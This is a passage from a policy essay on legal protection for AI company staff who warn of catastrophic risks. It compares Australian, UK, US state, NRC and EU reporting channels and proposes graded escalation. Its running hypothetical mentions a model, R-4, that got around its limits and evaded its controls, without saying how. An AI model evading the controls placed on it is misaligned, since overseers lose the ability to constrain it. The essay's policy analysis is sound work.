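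In Australia, AustLII's *Corporations Act 2001* sets out an "emergency disclosure" to a journalist or member of parliament. The person making it must have reasonable grounds to believe the information concerns a "substantial and imminent danger" to health, safety or the natural environment. They must already have made a protected report of the same information, which according to Whistleblowing Service's *Whistleblower rights and protections* means a report to ASIC or APRA, Australia's financial regulators. They must also notify the regulator in writing, and tell the journalist no more than necessary.

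The same section also has a slower route that does not require imminent danger. If 90 days have passed since the first report, and the person has no reasonable grounds to think that anyone is acting on it, they may go to a journalist or member of parliament when this would be in the public interest. They must again give written notice and limit what they reveal.

| Rule | Must the harm be likely? | Must the danger be imminent? | Must the person report it elsewhere first? |
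|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 43H | Danger must be "likely" | No | No, but skipping this may be unreasonable |
| Australia, emergency | Not stated, though "substantial" may imply it | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, after 90 days | Not stated | No | Yes, and wait for action |

The planned-model warning concerns training that starts in three months. Because of the waiting period, an employee who reported the danger to a regulator today could not speak to a journalist until about the time training began. That would be too late to affect the decision to train, but about six months before the release. The emergency route would be faster, but a court could easily find that an attack at least nine months away is not imminent.

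### Dissent without proof of danger

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, lets its staff formally dispute a decision without having to show that the decision is dangerous. While a document is a draft, an employee can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has settled its position, the employee can submit a *differing professional opinion*. NRC (2015) defined this as a "conscientious expression of a judgment or position" that differs from an established view or decision. It can concern technical, legal or policy questions, and contractors can submit one too.

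A case goes through these steps:

1. The employee submits the opinion.
2. A panel of at least three people reviews it. The employee can nominate one of them.
3. The panel reports its findings to a senior manager, who decides.
4. An employee who disagrees with the decision can appeal.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a 2017 dispute over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval of a plant owner's requests. A review panel reported on 5 June, and the director of the NRC's reactor office made a decision on 28 June. On 21 July the agency published the opinions, the panel's report and the decision. The article says that because the panel has at least three members, it will never have a majority sympathetic to the person who complained.

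An NRC chart shows no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, at an agency with roughly 3,000 to 4,000 employees. This is some evidence against the fear that a low threshold would overwhelm officials, but the count would also be low if people were afraid to file.

Good evidence on retaliation is harder to find. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194*, in 2002 a special NRC panel interviewed people who had filed opinions, and the agency's inspector general regularly surveys the workforce about both procedures. Submitting an opinion does not by itself create a legal claim, because the employee still has to meet the conditions of the Whistleblower Protection Act. An NRC engineer can therefore face much the same gap in legal protection as the Californian employee with the ambiguous log.

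Slow handling has also been a problem. NRC (2023) added a "rapid resolution process" and new time targets, but the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) still recommended faster handling and ways to settle disputes without escalating them. It also recommended that the agency keep matching its response to the safety significance of each dispute. Considering severity is sensible here because it determines how much work goes into a dispute, not whether the employee may raise it.

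An AI company could copy most of this. A researcher who objected to putting R-4 in charge of data centers without a shutdown system would only have to explain the disagreement, and a panel would have to examine it. But the process would be less independent than the NRC's, because the company would be judging a decision from which it expected to profit and could keep the result secret. The NRC is a public agency, and it published the 2017 record. Including an outside expert on the company's panel would help, particularly if the employee could choose the expert.

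### Where AI staff can report now

In California, covered employees can report through the internal channel at a large frontier developer, or to the state attorney general or a federal authority. From 1 January 2027, Illinois will also let covered employees report to its attorney general or emergency management agency.

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). In November she announced an AI unit, which will enforce the state's RAISE Act from 1 January 2027. Her office was still assembling the team at the time (*New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, 2026).

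The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act, opened an encrypted reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the act, and the office can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report.

These recipients may be unable to do much about a danger that breaks no law. James's appeal covers "unsafe" practices, but the powers her office cites concern violations, such as fraud, hacking, poor data security and failure to comply with the RAISE Act. The European tool is for reporting breaches. LawAI found that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. California's whistleblower hotline is supposed to refer calls to the appropriate authority, but there may be no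 such authority for a lawful danger.

An official without the power to stop a project can still use a warning. The most promising step is to compare the warning with the company's published safety framework, because a broken commitment could be a violation the official can act on. Officials could also tell legislators about the gap in the law, though this might reveal who reported the danger.

Confidentiality is also less certain than it should be. The Illinois General Assembly exempted "any covered employee report made under Section 30" from the state's public records law, but the act's whistleblower clause is Section 20. Section 30 only says that the act adds to duties under other laws. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Illinois should correct it so that employees know whether a stranger could obtain a copy of their warning.

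### The extinction warning at each level

The table uses the detailed version of the extinction warning, which includes facts about R-4 and an estimate of 1 in 1,000. Its entries are for a case in which the company has broken no law and each law covers the employee.

| Recipient | Can the employee send it? | Protection from punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Internal channel, California | Yes, with a good-faith belief | None under SB 53 without reasonable cause |
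| A dissent process like the NRC's | Yes, since disagreement is enough | Depends on the company's rules |
| California attorney general | Yes | Doubtful, because 1 in 1,000 may not be "material" |
| Illinois attorney general | Yes | Better, since good faith is enough, but the danger must be substantial and specific |
| New York attorney general | Yes, anonymously | Uncertain under section 740 |
| European AI Office | Not really, since the tool is for breaches | None without a breach |
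| British press | Yes | None if the harm must be likely |
| Australian press, after 90 days | Yes | Possible, if the first report qualified |

An employee can give this warning in good faith with thin evidence, and probably even while mistakenly believing that the law treats a 1 in 1,000 risk as material. An employee who thought the risk too small to matter could not honestly use the channel, but few people who thought that about a risk of human extinction would send a warning.

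The warning is easy to submit inside the company, but its legal protection is weak almost everywhere. Under a better graded system, the employee's honest judgment would be enough to protect the warning in the internal channel, and the facts about R-4 would be enough to protect it in a confidential report to a government office with technical staff. The estimate of 1 in 1,000 would not by itself justify giving a newspaper the details of how R-4 got around its limits.

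### Whether a confidential channel buries the warning

The main objection to graded protection is that a company can ignore a private warning without outsiders finding out. This problem is worse for unprecedented dangers. Evidence of them is usually weak at first, so graded protection would send the warnings to the people who have the most to lose by acting on them. The company could also cite its private reporting channel as proof that it takes safety seriously.

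SB 53 requires monthly updates on the company's investigation and what it has done. This is better than no updates, but a company could report every month that the matter is still under review. The law would work better if it set a deadline for a decision and required written reasons.

**Reports to the board** make it harder for senior people to claim they weren't told. Under SB 53, officers and directors must see the warnings and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused of wrongdoing in the warning. But if a warning arrives just after a quarterly report, the board may not see it for nearly three months, and the planned model could be in training by then.

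A **right to escalate** is the strongest answer, because it gives the company a reason to respond. Californian employees can already go to the attorney general without waiting, but they need reasonable cause to be protected. A company's failure to respond strengthens the case for telling someone else, even though it does not improve the evidence. The law could therefore protect a good-faith report to a confidential government office once the company has gone, say, 30 days without a reasoned answer. The period would have to be shorter for urgent dangers.

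If the company gave a reasoned answer, the employee would have to explain what was wrong with it before taking the warning further. This would separate warnings the company has buried from those it has examined and rejected. The Australian 90-day rule separates them less clearly, because an investigation that finds no danger may or may not count as "action" to address the matter.

The press would remain the last resort, and Australia's limit on how much a person may reveal would be worth copying. A journalist doesn't need to know how a model evaded its controls to report that the company refused to build a shutdown system.

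But escalation only works if it leads to somebody who can act. If an employee reports confidentially to an office that can do nothing, they have a good reason to go to the press next. A legislature that wants to keep AI secrets out of the press should give the confidential recipient some power to act on dangers that break no law, at least the power to demand documents and question the company's staff.
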